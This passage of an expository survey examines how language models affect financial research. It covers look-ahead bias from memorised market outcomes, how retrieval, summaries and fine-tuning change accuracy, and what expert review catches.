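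Researchers also have a direct incentive to submit such papers in large numbers. Novy-Marx and Velikov calculated that if Google Scholar indexed just one version of each of their 96 papers, Novy-Marx would gain at least 288 citations and Velikov at least 384. Submissions to journals and conferences have already surged, according to Penn State, and *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) notes that arXiv began capping submissions in October 2026. It is not known how much of the increase in finance comes from papers like these.

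AI can make checking cheaper as well. Gao and Xiao had agents re-examine ten published papers, mostly in information systems but also in finance and economics, under many reasonable specifications. Each paper took hours of computing and tens of dollars. Five of the ten papers explicitly claimed that a result was robust when the data did not support that claim. Under the assumptions of *AI-Augmented Research*, reviewers would check authors with a wider range of reputations only if the cost of checking fell by a larger proportion than the cost of writing.

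Checks of this kind test the statistics but not the theory. A reviewer who reruns every regression still won't learn whether the author thought of the explanation before or after seeing the results. Novy-Marx and Velikov therefore suggest judging an economic story partly by new predictions that go beyond the finding it was written to explain. For example, if good offices attract and keep talented staff, companies with high rents should lose fewer employees to competitors. A researcher could check this with staffing records that weren't used in the original search.

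## Forecasts that repeat remembered outcomes

A language model's forecast can fit the past because the outcome was in its training texts, which is a different problem from a researcher searching one history until a stock-market signal fits it. The model's problem is a form of look-ahead bias, in which a forecaster being tested on past data already has information from after the forecast date. A test on past data, called a backtest, is supposed to use only what people knew at the time. With an ordinary statistical model, the researcher can leave out all later data, but a language model also has later information in its parameters, which the researcher can't remove.

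Suppose a model's training cutoff is 31 December 2024. On 14 May 2024, the imaginary Norvale Bakeries announced it had lost a supermarket contract. The next day its shares rose 9% because a rival offered to buy the company, and newspapers wrote about the bid for months. In 2026 a researcher shows the model only the headline about the lost contract and asks whether it is good or bad for the share price. The model answers "good", and the backtest records a 9% gain, although the headline gave readers no reason to buy on 14 May. For a similar headline from March 2026, the training texts contain no later coverage, so the model must rely on the headline alone.

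A few such cases can distort an average. Suppose every trade gains or loses 2%, the model can genuinely pick the right direction 52% of the time, and it recalls the outcome for a share $m$ of the trades. Its average return per trade is then

$$2\%\times\left[2\bigl(m+0.52(1-m)\bigr)-1\right]$$

Without recall this is 0.08%. If the model recalls 30% of the outcomes, it is 0.66%, about eight times as much.

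### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for old economic figures and market prices. The model's training data ends in October 2023. In the basic test, the prompt gave only the name of the series and a date, for example asking for the level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on a particular day. These were the average errors:

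| Figure | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

The large index errors after the cutoff don't measure forecasting ability, because the model had no recent prices to start from. When the researchers supplied the previous two closing levels, the S&P 500 error after the cutoff was only 0.64%, since the index seldom moves far in a day. The direction of the move is more informative. With those two levels, GPT-4o predicted it correctly on 80.8% of days before the cutoff and 54.4% afterwards.

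Recall was best for large companies and recent years. In the decade before the cutoff, the average error for month-end share prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. Backtests that cover large companies are therefore most at risk of repeating remembered outcomes.

### Telling the model to ignore the future

Researchers sometimes instruct a model to use only information from before the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on quarterly GDP growth with a pretend cutoff of December 2010, and the result depended on where they put the instruction. Putting it only in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made almost no difference. The model was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined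 to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its average error on the other 13 was 0.59 points.

The second result looks more like compliance, but it doesn't show what the model would have forecast without the later data. The model may have given the kind of answer a forecaster in 2010 would have given, while the later figures remained in its parameters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that this can't be determined from outputs alone, since a correct forecast may come from skill or recall, and a wrong one may come from a real or imitated lack of information.

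The same problem affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may label a 2007 article about housing as negative, when a reader in 2007 would have found it optimistic. Supplying only documents from 2007 doesn't help, because the model's parameters still reflect the later accounts. Copying a reported number from a filing is usually safe, since knowing the future wouldn't change the right answer.

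### How much recall inflates results

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of five trading agents before and after the cutoff. In these programs, a language model decides what to buy and sell. All five used GPT-4o and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks, first from April to September 2021 and then from July to December 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.79% and 13.35%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above the risk-free rate by its volatility, were 51% to 62% lower.

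An agent that had earned 40% in the first period would therefore have earned between 11% and 20% in the second. That is a steep fall, but not the "statistical zero" that the paper's introduction describes. Recall may not explain the whole fall, because two half-years can differ in many ways even when the market rises equally in both. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 over the same dates, in a period after GPT-3.5's training data ends. But GPT-4o is also the more capable model, which could by itself produce a gap in their results.

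Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall separately for each company and date. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, without supplying any news. The allowed answers were "up", "down" and "unknown". Their measure of recall is the total probability of the first two:

$$L=P(\text{up})+P(\text{down})$$

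In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. The model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999 when given only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date.

The researchers then had the model label 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A label one step better predicted a next-day return that was higher by

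$$0.141\%+0.162\%\times L$$

The labels therefore predicted returns more than twice as strongly when the model was certain of the outcome ($L=1$) as when it recalled nothing ($L=0$). A one-standard-deviation increase in $L$ strengthened the prediction by about 32% of its average size. In a second test, which used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending, the figure was about 12%.

Some of the 32% may have another cause, because recall was strongest in years of heavy news coverage, when headlines may have mattered more. The researchers looked for the same pattern in 2024, after the model's cutoff, and found no significant effect. But $L$ was almost zero on every date that year, so the test was unlikely to detect one. Their more direct evidence is that the model's answers about dates, given without seeing any headline, predicted returns before the cutoff.

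Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, again without giving it any data (*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*). It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

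Look-ahead bias can also enter through the data. Wang tested a simple rule for trading on headlines without a language model. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed. It lost 0.07% per trade with the actual publication times and trades at the next opening price.

### Testing only on new data

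The most reliable remedy is to test a model only on dates after its cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies a strict version of this to economic statistics, by evaluating forecasts in real time. The drawback is that the sample is short. For a Sharpe ratio measured over $T$ years, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

After one year, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.9 wide, matching the median width Wang found for runs of about that length. Distinguishing a true ratio of 0.5 from zero would take about 15 years, and few people would still be using the model by then. Wang had only eight or nine months of data from after GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff.

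As a compromise, researchers often report results for many dates before a model's training cutoff and add a small sample of later dates as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject this because a small sample often shows no significant difference even when recall is substantial. The cutoff can also be uncertain. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its developer reports, which makes any comparison of the months just before and after the reported date less reliable.

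### Models trained up to a date

Another remedy is to train a separate model for each year, using only text collected by then. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the headline study. They labeled headlines from 2019, for instance, with the model whose cutoff was 2018. They then labeled every year's headlines again with the 2024 model.

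A one-standard-deviation increase in the label predicted a next-day return 0.283% higher with the date-limited models and 0.330% higher with the 2024 model, an effect about 17% larger. The paper also reports a "lookahead premium" of 0.264%. This measures how well the differences between the two sets of labels predicted returns, so it doesn't mean that look-ahead bias nearly doubled the overall result.

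These models are much weaker than a current chatbot. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours of processor time to train. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the 2024 model scored about 24%, no better than guessing. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with 4 billion parameters that come closer to ordinary models of their kind but still lag behind, particularly on some reasoning tasks. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces models for every year from 1999, notes that old text is also scarce. A date-limited model can label headlines in a fair backtest, but its results don't show how well a far larger model would have forecast the same events.

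### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can keep the capable model and mask clues that might trigger recall, such as company names and dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked these, along with numbers and places, in transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the right quarter and year from one masked transcript. It named the company correctly for every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, 66% of calls by large companies generally, and 31% of calls by small ones.

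The company behind a short text is harder to identify. When the researchers masked single headlines about the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. Always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% expected from random guessing.

A model can also identify a company without recalling what happened to its shares. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, GPT-4o identified it in 21% of cases before the cutoff and 29% after it, so it could often work out the name from general knowledge of the business. For dates before the cutoff, though, recognising the company can help the model recall the outcome.

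Masking can also remove information that a forecast legitimately needs. A mention of weak phone sales in China is useful to an analyst, but it also points to Apple. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that masking weakened models' ability to extract useful signals from financial text. Leaving in the numbers and dates, or the names of companies and executives, restored much, but not all, of the signal. If a forecast gets worse after masking, the model may have lost either a remembered outcome or relevant facts. Only data from after the cutoff can help distinguish between these explanations.

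Removing a company's name can improve a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) found better results with anonymous headlines than with the originals within the training period. General knowledge about the company may have distracted the model from the news. A method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) leaves the text intact. It prompts the model to recall past outcomes and subtracts the resulting token scores from those for the forecast. This avoids losing information, but it's still impossible to prove from the forecasts alone that all the recall is gone.

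### Skill that remains after the cutoff

Some forecasting skill survives on new data. Gao and colleagues tested their model on dates in 2024 about which it recalled practically nothing. A label one step more favorable predicted a next-day return 0.44% higher, about twice the average effect before the cutoff. The model's predictions of capital spending remained statistically significant. Yan and colleagues' date-limited models also predicted returns in years they had no data from.

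Wang got a less encouraging result from 91 runs of trading agents based on six models. None of the runs produced a significant return beyond what the agent's exposure to the market and to well-known investment styles explained. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues tested whether a label predicted the next day's return across a broad range of companies, while Wang's agents made weekly decisions about 56 large ones. In Wang's data for 2026, the price movement that remained an hour after a headline was too small to distinguish from zero. A model can therefore judge news correctly without helping an investor profit, because the price has already moved.

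## What supplying private data changes

Unlike forecasts, most of the figures in a research report are already in a filing or a company's accounts, so a model that can read those records shouldn't need to guess them. Users can supply the records directly or through retrieval, give the model a summary that another model wrote, or fine-tune it on similar texts. These methods have had very different effects in tests, and some made the output worse.

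### One model with and without the filing

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tested one model on the same questions with different amounts of help. The full benchmark has 10,231 questions about 40 companies traded in the US, and it lists the answer to each question with the supporting page of the filing. One question is what Boeing's cost of goods sold was in 2022. The researchers used a sample of 150 questions and checked every answer by hand.

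These results are for GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from that year. The last column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out the questions the model declined to answer.

| Material supplied | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 9% | 3% | 88% | 26% |
| Passages retrieved from all filings | 19% | 13% | 68% | 41% |
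| Passages retrieved from the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% | 18% |
| The whole filing | 79% | 17% | 4% | 18% |
| The right page | 85% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

With the whole filing, the model answered almost nine times as many questions correctly as it did closed-book. It also gave more wrong answers, because it no longer declined to answer. A somewhat larger share of its answers were correct than in the closed-book test, though that test produced only 19 answers. Retrieval from all the filings was the riskiest setup for a reader, since about two in five of the answers were wrong.

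The choice of model mattered too. With the same collection of filings, Meta's Llama 2 also answered 19% of the questions correctly, but it rarely declined to answer and got 70% wrong. Islam and colleagues found that many of the wrong answers in the study came with a coherent justification and sometimes a long calculation.

Even the order of the prompt had a large effect. When the researchers put the question before the filing instead of after it, GPT-4-Turbo's share of right answers fell from 79% to 25%. They suspect that the model lost track of the question over thousands of tokens of text. When the model received only the relevant page, the order made little difference.

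### Finding the passage and reading it

The result for the right page makes it possible to split the errors into two parts. If $A_{\text{page}}$ is the accuracy with the right page and $A_{\text{search}}$ the accuracy when software has to find it, then

$$100\%-A_{\text{search}}=\underbrace{(100\%-A_{\text{page}})}_{\text{reading and calculating}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{page}}-A_{\text{search}})}_{\text{finding}}$$

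When GPT-4-Turbo had to rely on retrieval from all filings, reading and calculating cost 15 points and finding cost 66.

Newer systems make fewer errors on these questions, both in finding the right pages and in reading and calculating from them. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, used the same 150 questions. Conventional retrieval, with a single search per question, got 24% right, not much better than in 2023. The researchers then let the model run the search itself. It could try several phrasings, look for a term inside one document, open the document at a chosen line, and search again if the passage didn't answer the question. GPT-5-mini got 92% right this way and 94% when given the right pages, so search problems accounted for 2 points of the shortfall and errors in reading and calculating for the other 6.

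The 2 points correspond to three questions, so the difference could easily be chance. The search also used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. The sample questions and their answers have been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned some of them in training. Running GPT-5-mini closed-book on the same questions would indicate how much this matters.

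Questions that involve several filings are much harder. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 7,500 questions about filings by 43 companies. Language models helped write the questions, and people checked them. One third concern a single passage, one third compare companies, and one third follow a company over several years. This table gives the share of fully correct answers. The last row is GPT-5's best result with any of the search methods, on a smaller sample of 500 questions per type.

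| | One passage | Comparing companies | Following one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92% | 83% | 86% |
| GPT-5 with the right passages (and web search) | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5 with five retrieved passages | 26% | 11% | 19% |

Strict grading explains part of the gap between this 43% and the 94% on FinanceBench, because an answer that is sound but leaves out an important point doesn't count as correct. On the single-passage questions, 41% of GPT-5's answers were sound but incomplete, and only 15% contained a factual error or contradiction. On comparisons between companies, 29% contained such errors.

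One of the errors involved a company whose share of revenue from a region fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023. The model found both percentages but swapped the years, so it reported a rise. An analyst who checked only that both numbers appeared in the filings would have missed the error.

Search failed most often on comparison questions. The best method returned a relevant passage in its first ten results for fewer than 10% of them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that failed searches were the main reason for the low scores with retrieval. Their software searched only once per question, so a model that can search repeatedly might do much better.

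A correct answer doesn't prove that the search found all the necessary evidence. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a test of root-cause diagnosis in finance, records separately whether the model chose the right cause and whether it had received enough evidence. Of 437 cases, 95 failed because the search had missed necessary evidence, and 15 failed despite having it. But 254 of the 318 correct diagnoses were also made without complete evidence. The model was right in 81% of cases with sufficient evidence and 73% of cases without it, so accuracy alone would hardly have shown how often the search failed.

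Accuracy can also depend on how the supplied text is formatted. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes software that automatically adjusted the instructions and tools around GPT-5.6 Sol to improve its answers about US Treasury Bulletins. One adjusted version scored about 8 points higher than the original, but 5 points lower than the original when the researchers changed only the format of the retrieved text. They suspect that it relied on where units and notes usually appear. A later version, which they had also tested with the changed format, got about 69% right in a final test, and the format barely affected its score.

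Attaching the whole document avoids the search, but *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that models sometimes failed to process all of it, and their answers did not indicate this.

### Mistakes with the right table supplied

Giving a model better access to text does little to improve its arithmetic. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), a study based on the exams for chartered financial analysts, retrieval improved accuracy on conceptual questions by 2 to 3 points and had almost no effect on calculations. The choice of model affected calculations far more. GPT-4o got about 45% of them right, while the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini got about 90%.

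In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the errors models still make when they have the tables. They took the management discussions from the 10-Ks of 453 large US companies, removed one number at a time, and asked models to restore it from the report's tables and the surrounding sentences. Of the 2,406 numbers in the test, Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Many smaller models did far worse.

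At 95.6% accuracy, a report with 50 figures would still contain about two errors. Many errors involved scale or units, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Gemini gave the right number in 97.8% of cases but the right unit in only 93.1%. Claude was correct on 97.0% of figures it could copy from one cell, but on only 82.6% of comparisons between periods.

Some figures took several steps. One 10-K states that a property fund paid $20.2 million for a 90% interest in a venture that bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. The researchers removed the $20.2 million. A table in the report gave an ownership share of 18.1% and put that share of the centre's mortgage at $7.2 million. In millions of dollars, the whole mortgage and the fund's payment are therefore

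$$\frac{7.2}{0.181}\approx 39.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times(62.1-39.8)\approx 20.1$$

which matches the filing apart from rounding. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned this way. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and took 90% of the purchase price, which gave $55.9 million. That figure is almost three times too high, but nothing in the sentence would alert a reader who hadn't seen the table.

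Zhang and colleagues report that the best models made errors on 10% to 20% of the most complex calculations. There were ten of these calculations, so Gemini made one mistake and Claude made two. The selection probably also favoured these models, because the researchers kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged the context sufficient to restore it. This may have excluded the hardest cases. On a smaller set of 300 numbers finance experts selected, the three models scored between 90% and 95%.

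All the documents in these tests were public. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to confidential data, because it checks answers about financial obligations against the records in a company's accounting and ordering system. For accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.56 out of 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.67, and an agent built for this kind of work scored 0.77, though its margin of error overlaps with GPT-5.5's. A model is unlikely to have seen such records in training, so when a search fails, it can't recall the answer from memory, as it sometimes can with a well-known company's 10-K.

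### When a summary replaces the filing

In multi-step research systems, one model often summarizes a filing and another draws a conclusion from the summary. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether summarizing changes the conclusion. They collected 300 management discussions from 10-Qs and 297 earnings call transcripts from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms. GPT-5.4 mini reduced each text to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

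The researchers then gave a second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, either the full text or the summary. It estimated the probability of three outcomes for the share's return over the next quarter: "bear" (below −5%), "neutral", and "bull" (above 5%). These labels resemble sell, hold and buy recommendations, but the researchers instructed the model to assess only the disclosure and ignore the share's price and valuation. They averaged three runs and took the most likely label as the decision.

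Gemini doesn't always reach the same decision when it reads the same text twice, so the researchers had it reread the full texts to measure this random variation.

| What Gemini read the second time | Decisions changed, filings | Decisions changed, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| A plain summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep the context | 21.3% | 22.2% |
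| The better of two such summaries, after a check against the source | 20.3% | 18.5% |

Subtracting the first row from the second puts the effect of a plain summary at about 22 points for filings and 15 for calls. This is approximate because random variation can also cancel a change that the summary caused. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the decisions instead of Gemini, plain summaries changed 29.9% of decisions for filings and 25.9% for calls.

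Many of these changes are less dramatic than they sound. In a popular account of the study, Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, describes them as switches between buy and sell, but the study counts any change of label, including from neutral to bull. A small shift can be enough. To measure its size, the researchers used the total variation distance, where $p_s$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities Gemini gave after reading the source and the compressed text:

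$$d=\tfrac12\sum_v |p_c(v)-p_s(v)|$$

Suppose the full text gives probabilities of 20% for bear, 35% for neutral and 45% for bull, and the summary gives 20%, 45% and 35%. The decision changes from bull to neutral, but the distance between the two sets of probabilities is only 0.10. For filings, the average distance was 0.172 with plain summaries and 0.078 when Gemini reread the full text.

The summaries could be factually correct and still change the decision, because they kept the headline results and dropped the facts needed to interpret them. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision, it restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added routine or randomly chosen facts.

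In one earnings call, for example, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described the Golden Dome missile-defence project as an opportunity they could not yet quantify, and warned that older programmes might still cause losses. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. Gemini's decision was bullish when it was given that summary, but neutral when it was given either the full transcript or another summary that kept both qualifications.

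These results measure consistency and don't show whether the decision based on the full text was right. No human analysts took part. In a separate test with a commercial forecasting product, Lee and colleagues compared predictions with actual returns. Predictions from plain summaries were worse than those from the full text, while the checked summaries improved the predictions' correlation with returns by 8.3%. The paper gives only relative changes, so the improvement may be small in absolute terms.

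An earlier result also suggests that shorter text can help. According to *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's summaries of filings and calls were more informative than the originals. A summary that makes useful information easier to find by cutting padding can still omit a caveat that matters for a particular company.

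### Fine-tuning and ready-made figures

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that fine-tuning a model on financial text can make it insert figures that aren't in the source. They tuned one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They tuned a second version on the same examples plus 500 finance questions with answers and 2,000 calculation exercises.

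All three models then summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from real 10-Ks. Half of the texts contained no currency amounts, so a faithful summary of those texts couldn't contain any either. Software flagged a summary if it gave a currency amount that the software couldn't trace to the source.

| Model | All texts | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts |
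|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Tuned on financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Tuned on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last model, but its tables and detailed results give 90.8%. The base model's true rate is lower than 5.4%, because most of its flagged figures were correct amounts from real 10-Ks that the software failed to match. The same fault could have raised the tuned models' rates in the last column. It doesn't affect the column for texts without amounts, where any currency figure must be invented, and the contrast with the base model is even larger in that column.

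Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations makes the problem worse, but this holds only for the texts with amounts. On the texts without amounts, the version trained on calculations did slightly better than the one trained on writing alone.

The tuned models often repeated the same invented amounts across summaries. The first gave "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, and the second gave "USD 1011 million" in 50%. Both seem to have learned that a financial summary includes revenue, growth and cash flow, and to have filled in memorised figures. One source text stated that a company's data-centre revenue had risen 142%. The base model repeated this correctly. The first tuned model left it out and reported total revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a fall in operating income, none of which was in the text.

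The second tuned model had 3,500 training examples and the first had 1,000, so the number of examples could have caused the difference between them. As a control, Li and Liu trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, a lower share than either of the other tuned versions, which suggests that the type of training data mattered more than the quantity.

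But on synthetic texts, this control tended to repeat one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left little room for invented figures. This must affect the 26-point gap between the control and the second tuned model, because Li and Liu calculate the gap from the same 64.6%, though they argue that it isn't affected. The control still makes it unlikely that more examples alone caused the increase, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much the calculation exercises contributed.

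Fine-tuning did improve some other skills. On a five-point scale, the first tuned model's score for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9, though its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A version tuned only on calculations got 32% of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, while the base model got none. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at calculating but no less likely to make up a figure it doesn't have.

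Larger tests also show that models can do well on narrow tasks without being reliable in general. When given the right passage, Fin-R1, a model tuned for finance, answered 57% of Fin-RATE's single-passage questions correctly, a higher share than GPT-5. It got only 3% right when it had to compare companies. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness of such models to "template-based guessing", in which the models fill gaps with familiar financial patterns.

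Li and Liu's result shows that fine-tuning can cause this failure, but not how often it does. They used one small model that is now three years old, and the training examples and most of the test texts were synthetic. A bank that tuned a current model on thousands of varied research notes, each paired with its source, might get a different result, especially if some examples taught the model to omit figures that the source doesn't give.

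### Documents that displace better knowledge

Supplied documents can also make an answer worse when they are narrow or outdated and outweigh better information from the model's training. Dowling and Lucey suspected this when the outline based on supplied abstracts got the lowest average rating.

A simple calculation indicates when to expect such harm. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers correctly without documents, and $d$ the probability that the supplied document leads to the right answer. Suppose the model follows the document with probability $q$ and otherwise relies on its training, whatever the quality of the document. The change in accuracy is then

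$$qd+(1-q)a-a=q(d-a)$$

For the cash flow of a small company like Norvale, $a$ is close to zero, so supplying the right filing raises accuracy a lot. Suppose instead the question is how rising interest rates affect bond prices, which the model answers correctly 95% of the time. If the user supplies only an old memo about one unusual bond, which leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and the model follows it 80% of the time, accuracy falls by 28 percentage points. A model that follows its documents more closely gains more from good ones and loses more from bad ones.

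Test results fit this pattern, though none of the tests measures these probabilities directly. Supplying filings greatly improved GPT-4-Turbo's results on FinanceBench, where it could answer few questions without them. Retrieval added only 2 to 3 points on conceptual exam questions, which a model can often answer from its training. In Fin-RATE, adding web search when GPT-4.1 already had the right passages lowered its scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points, though chance may explain part of so small a drop.

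Irrelevant documents can reduce accuracy even when the model also has the right ones. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a study outside finance, found that accuracy fell further when the researchers added distracting documents to relevant ones. Models can easily confuse financial filings because different companies describe similar events in almost the same words. In one Fin-RATE answer, a model attributed another company's improving cash position to the water company Cadiz, whose own cash position had worsened.

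The opposite conflict occurs when learned information overrides a correct document. Li and Liu's tuned models, for example, replaced growth of 142% with figures between 11% and 14%. A user who supplies a filing therefore can't assume that the figures in the answer come from that filing.

Telling a model to use only the supplied document improves grounding, but the accuracy of its answers then depends on that document. If a user supplies Norvale's uncorrected 10-K, the model will repeat the false margin of 9.4%, even if it has learned the corrected one from later news. The most useful answer would give both margins and explain the correction, but a model strictly instructed to ignore outside knowledge can't do this.

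### Why the results don't add up to one gain

The measured changes differ in direction as well as size:

| Route | Study | Task | Model (year of release) | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole filing in the prompt | Islam and colleagues | 150 questions on filings | GPT-4-Turbo (2023) | Right answers rose from 9% closed-book to 79% |
| Retrieval from all filings | Islam and colleagues | The same questions | GPT-4-Turbo (2023) | Right answers rose from 9% closed-book to 19% |
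| Search run by the model | Suresh and colleagues | The same questions | GPT-5-mini (2025) | 92% right, against 24% with conventional retrieval |
| Retrieval for exam questions | *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* | Chartered financial analyst exams | GPT-4o, o1 (2024) and o3-mini (2025) | 2 to 3 points more on concepts, almost none on calculations |
| Summary in place of the full text | Lee and colleagues | Bear, neutral or bull decisions | GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 22 points more changed decisions for filings and 15 for calls, after subtracting reruns |
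| Fine-tuning | Li and Liu | 240 financial summaries | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023) | Summaries with invented amounts rose from 5.4% to 82.5% and 90.8% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they count different things. An increase is good for right answers, bad for invented amounts, and may be either for changed decisions. The studies also used different baselines. Islam and colleagues compared documents with no documents, Suresh and colleagues compared two ways of searching, and Lee and colleagues compared a summary with the full text. The 70-point gain from a whole filing also depends on the questions, since GPT-4-Turbo could answer so few of them from memory. The gain would probably be smaller for questions about a famous company's annual revenue, and could be larger for questions about a company's unpublished accounts, which no model has learned.

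## What expert review catches and misses

A model with the right filing in its prompt still gets some figures wrong, so advice on using AI for research usually recommends involving a human expert. That expert may do one of three different jobs: steer the model while it drafts, judge whether the finished text is good enough, or check its claims against the sources.

The 2023 experiment tested steering, but its reviewers judged only the text, so it can't show whether steering made any claim more accurate. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues more broadly that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. It compares different set-ups with only 20 runs of each, and it treats the patterns it found in how people and AI work together as exploratory.

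### Judging a finished text

A reader can often tell a thorough report from a thin one without opening a source. Haque and colleagues compared reports by professional analysts and AI research agents on a four-point scale. One firm's analysts scored 3.73 for depth and 3.00 for coherence. The best agent, Gemini, scored 2.31 overall, although it scored higher than the professionals for how it set out its assumptions. Scores like these don't measure accuracy, but they can help an editor decide to send back a shallow draft.

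Whole research papers may be harder to judge. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had a language model referee economics papers, some of them AI-generated. The model could separate stronger papers from weaker ones but struggled to distinguish the best generated papers from real ones of top-journal quality. It also favoured well-known economists, prominent institutions and male authors. The experiment doesn't show how well human economists would do. Nor do the 2023 reviewers' judgments, since those reviewers knew that ChatGPT had written what they read.

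Human referees sometimes miss faults that a search would reveal. Referees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted papers with more than 100 invented citations in total, according to an investigation described in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026).

### Looking for known errors

The best test of expert review comes from the social sciences. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) gave teams of researchers published articles with their data and code. The organisers had already found coding errors in these articles but had not yet made them public, so they could compare each team's report with a list of known errors. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*.

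The experiment took place at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. It involved 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, in 103 teams of about three. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were told not to read the article, the code or the data themselves, a rule the organisers could not enforce.

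Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, find errors, and propose two robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different reasonable choices. Major errors were those that could in theory affect the article's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
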